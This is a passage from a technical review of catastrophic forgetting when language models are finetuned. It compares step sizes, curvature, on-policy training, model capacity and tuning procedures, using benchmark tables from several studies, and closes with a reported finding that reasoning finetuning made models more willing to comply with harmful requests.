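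Rofin and colleagues found that smaller constant steps cause less forgetting at equal training loss, and the leading term of the bound can't explain this either. Halving η roughly doubles the number of steps needed, so the sum of η√L over the run stays about the same. Only the second term, which contains the curvature limit H, gets smaller.

The leading term also overstates the damage by treating every small change in an old answer's probability as harmful. Near a minimum of the pretraining loss, small increases in the probability of some answers nearly cancel small decreases in others, and most of the remaining damage comes from curvature. The loss-based account therefore complements the curvature account. With SGD, a high loss allows a longer step, and curvature determines how much damage that step does.

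Curvature may even be why FINCH works. FINCH enlarges the steps as the loss falls, much like the warmup that Alimisis and colleagues derived by assuming that curvature falls with the loss. To test this, we could track the critical step size during standard finetuning and FINCH. If curvature is responsible, the step size should exceed the critical value early in the standard run but mostly stay below it with FINCH.

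### Small steps and difficult tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, recommend small constant steps. They finetuned language models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, and ESCI, which asks whether a product matches a shopping query. A step size of 10⁻⁶ generally preserved instruction following, mathematics and coding better than 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵, and gave similar results on the new task. But in some cases small steps still caused a noticeable decline in general capabilities or left the model clearly behind on the new task.

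Their theory limits forgetting for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ measures how much each step changes the model's predictions, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps reduce only the second term, so the bound allows some forgetting however small the steps are. Prashant and colleagues object that the derivation approximates each step, and that the errors add up over a run. Smaller steps make each error smaller but also require more steps.

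Lin and colleagues also predict that the largest safe step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, where hard tokens are those to which the model gives a low probability. Four times as many hard tokens would halve the safe step size. This could explain why, on ESCI, a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶ when the training examples contained only the final label and no written reasoning.

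They therefore tried giving hard tokens less weight in the loss, a method they call TALR. On MedCalc, averaged over three models at a step size of 10⁻⁶, TALR raised the general score from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered medical accuracy from 53.4% to 50.1%. It impairs learning more when the hard tokens are what the model needs to learn. In the experiment with fictional authors, where every name and date was new, TALR reached only 62.5%.

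### Training on the model's own outputs

SFT usually trains a model on text that people or other models wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on outputs it has just generated, called on-policy data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The base model gives A a probability of 50%, B 10%, and wrong answers 40%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the model can solve the task by scaling their probabilities up to 83% and 17%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. If the SFT data always gives answer B, training pushes B towards 100%, and the divergence approaches log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models answer correctly, but SFT has changed the predictions much more than reinforcement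 learning has.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the base and finetuned models' predictions on the new task predicted forgetting well. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. For the classifier, they could work out which correct labels would change the model's predictions least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the target the model learns, not from the algorithm.

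In the same classifier, changes in activations explained only 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in weights only 34–58%, which is a problem for explanations based on movement. The weight measure that explained 58% multiplied each weight's squared change by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, a rough version of the quadratic forgetting formula. The full formula might do better, because the diagonal ignores interactions between weights, but this is still evidence that simple measures of distance and average curvature miss much of what matters for forgetting.

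Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in language models with up to 8 billion weights. The advantage mostly remained when they removed the penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before finetuning still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but generating fresh answers at the start of every epoch reduced forgetting substantially. Lowering the SFT step size from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ also reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs.

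Joshi, Srebro and Malach dispute the on-policy explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated several of the SFT experiments behind it with different step sizes and batch sizes. When they finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, reducing the step size and batch size lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues saw the most forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B finetuned on MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

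They then compared SFT with self-distillation finetuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which a copy of the model sees a worked answer and guides the model's own attempts. They chose each method's settings to maximise the gain on the new task minus the drop in old abilities:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
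| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT did about equally well on chemistry, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam and tolerated a wider range of step sizes. On-policy data therefore seems to help, but much of the forgetting that researchers attributed to SFT came from the settings they used.

This reply doesn't fully answer Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs for each method, and reinforcement learning still did better. Their language models were smaller, with 3 billion weights, and the two groups may have searched different ranges of settings. Reports of severe forgetting also continue to appear. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities after SFT. We would want to see results for a range of smaller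 step sizes before attributing such a drop to SFT itself.

The on-policy account is compatible with the curvature account, because training data affects the displacement u and the curvature of the pretraining loss affects how much damage u does.

### Running out of capacity

A model could also forget because it has no room for new information. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a language model with 6 million weights could store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens and then finetuned it on Spanish. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on changes to its English predictions. This tradeoff did not appear in a model pretrained on far fewer tokens.

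Another possible explanation for catastrophic overtraining is that longer pretraining uses up the model's capacity, which a smaller step size would not fix. The best evidence is that small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 epochs under a strong penalty on forgetting.

But capacity can't be the whole explanation. Marek and colleagues also pretrained models of the same size to the same loss with different step sizes, and those pretrained with larger steps forgot less after finetuning to the same Spanish loss. Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting with sharpness-aware minimization, without changing the model's size or training data. Curvature explains both results more naturally than capacity does. The two explanations may overlap, because a network near its capacity probably has fewer directions in which its weights can move harmlessly.

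Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 50 million weights. Larger models can still forget badly when the settings are poor, as Joshi and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-14B.

### When smaller steps lose more

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, provide a counterexample to the advice to use small steps. They finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. The table shows its scores before finetuning and after one or two epochs:

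| Benchmark | Base | 5 × 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 10⁻⁵, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 69.3% | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 54.3% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| TruthfulQA (helpful answers) | 94.4% | 79.3% | 61.6% | 63.6% |

After one epoch, the model trained with smaller steps had learned less mathematics and lost more of its ability to follow instructions and give helpful answers.

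A longer run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ suggests why. The IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 35.6% by step 20, recovered to 58.2% by step 80, and reached 68.4% by step 640, above where it began. At the low point, the model's answers on IFEval averaged about 28,000 tokens, compared with 3,700 before finetuning. The limit was 32,768, so the model probably reached it before finishing many of its answers. It had learned to reason at length but not yet when to stop. More mathematics training restored its ability to follow instructions, so the early drop was probably not a loss of knowledge.

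The smaller steps seem to have left the model in this dip for longer. Ignoring warmup and decay, one epoch (80 steps) at 10⁻⁵ adds up to the same total step size as 16 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the bottom of the dip. Two epochs at 10⁻⁵ correspond to 32 of the larger steps. The scores after two epochs were similar to the longer run's scores at step 40, which were 88.1% on MATH500, 69.5% on MMLU-Pro and 45.4% on IFEval.

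Large steps also eventually lowered scores on most benchmarks, including mathematics, when Ren and colleagues trained for 16 epochs at a constant step size of 10⁻⁴.

### Equal epochs and equal loss

Ren and colleagues compared step sizes after the same number of epochs, whereas Rofin and colleagues compared them at the same training loss, so their results don't contradict each other.

With equal epochs, every run takes the same number of steps, and a run with smaller steps usually makes less progress. It may forget less only because it has learned less, which could explain part of what Chen and colleagues saw at 10⁻⁵. It may also stop at an unlucky moment, as in the reasoning experiment. Comparing runs at equal epochs is useful when the compute budget is fixed, but we can't tell from it whether small steps lead to a better solution.

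When runs are compared at equal loss, the run with smaller steps trains for as many steps as it needs to reach that loss. Any remaining difference in forgetting must come from the path the weights took, including the effects of curvature and gradient noise. But the slower run can need far more compute.

Marek and colleagues measured this trade-off in their small models. Smaller finetuning steps reduced forgetting at equal Spanish loss, but with diminishing returns. Once the steps were small enough, cutting η further increased the number of steps in proportion without reducing forgetting any more. This is what we would expect if runs with very small steps all follow nearly the same path. It also means lowering the step size can remove only the forgetting that large steps add. To reduce the rest, developers need to change something else, such as the data, the loss or the base model.

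### Choosing a step size

No single value of η is safe for every model and task. Lin and colleagues treat 5 × 10⁻⁶ as fairly large, while Chen and colleagues treat 10⁻⁵ as small. The finetuning method matters too. In Lin and colleagues' experiments at 10⁻⁶, LoRA reached only 18% on MedCalc, compared with 53% for full finetuning. Developers therefore have to search for a good value, which depends on their goal.

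**Keeping general abilities.** Developers should measure old abilities during the search, because choosing by the new task alone can sacrifice them. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiment, choosing this way raised SFT's score on the new task by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on earlier abilities by 7.1 points. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved predicted which runs would forget badly.

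They suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a middle step size, then moving to a smaller step size if old abilities fall by more than 2 points and to a larger one otherwise. Once the search has narrowed to the best step size, they suggest checking whether a larger batch improves the overall trade-off. On their three tasks, this took four runs instead of 21. The search found the best settings for two of the tasks and came within 2.72 points of the best combined score on the third. Using only three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same settings as using their full set of nine.

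When a model is learning new facts or a new language, finetuning with small steps may take many more epochs than usual, so a poor result after two or three epochs doesn't mean small steps have failed. If the extra epochs take too much compute, FINCH is worth trying.

Developers can also use replay, which lets them take larger steps with much less forgetting. The form of replay matters when the original pretraining data isn't available. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while replaying another model's pretraining data. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on that data almost eliminated forgetting, but training the model to predict the data in the usual way made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second new dataset.

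**Learning long reasoning.** An early drop in general scores is not a good reason to lower η, and smaller steps may only prolong the drop. Falling scores together with very long answers suggest that the model needs more training. Safety needs separate testing, because Ren and colleagues found that the finetuned models became more willing to comply with harmful requests even as their reasoning improved.
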